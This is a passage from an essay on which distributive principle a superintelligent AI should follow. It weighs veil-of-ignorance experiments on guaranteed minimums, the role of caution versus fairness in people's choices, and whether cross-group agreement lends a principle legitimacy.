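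The students' concern about incentives may not apply to a world with a superintelligence. If machines did nearly all the work, a high minimum income would not threaten production, so the main argument for keeping it low would no longer hold. The same students might then choose a much higher threshold, or equal shares instead. Gabriel also expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, so a preference about a tree-harvesting assistant may not carry over to a superintelligence.

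People's choices behind the veil may also reflect only caution, rather than a sense of fairness. In the first study by Weidinger and colleagues, attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in these choices, while whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51 per cent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so those who had helped the worst off may have described their choice as fair even if they made it for another reason.

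The students' choice could be wrong even if they made it for good reasons. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think the choices have some ethical authority, because the conditions led the students to reason impartially and their backgrounds didn't predict which principle they chose. But Deck and colleagues warn against inferring what ought to happen from what people prefer. If the students had all accepted a rule that left disabled people to starve, their agreement would not have made it just. The experiments also left out animals and future people, as the vote on thresholds did.

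### Agreement among people who disagree

A principle's popularity may still be a reason to use it. People have different moral views, and a developer who gives a powerful AI his favourite theory imposes it on everyone else. A principle that people with different views can accept avoids some of that imposition, even if it isn't anyone's ideal. This argument from acceptability doesn't require the principle to be true.

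The experiments give it some support. A guaranteed minimum was the most common choice in Manitoba, which had a socialist government at the time, in communist Poland, and in the United States under Ronald Reagan. Of the 76 unanimous groups that Frohlich and Oppenheimer examined closely, 56 had at least one member who agreed to a principle that was not her first choice. In the AI assistant's first study, political views explained no more than 2.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil.

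But the students agreed more on the form of the rule than on the level of the minimum. Their attitudes to redistribution explained 44 per cent of the variation in where groups set it. An AI needs one value of θ, but groups asked for minimums as different as $2,000 and $24,000. Five students may settle such a difference by talking for half an hour, but eight billion people would need a procedure such as the vote described earlier, and the losers might not accept the result.

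The students also agreed to a moderate-sounding principle in a booklet, "Guarantee everyone a minimum, then maximise the average", without being asked whether they would accept what a superintelligence could do with it. It could take nearly everything they had above the minimum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, or let one person have the whole surplus. A better test would show people these consequences, let them revise the principle, and then ask whether they would still accept it if they could never change it.
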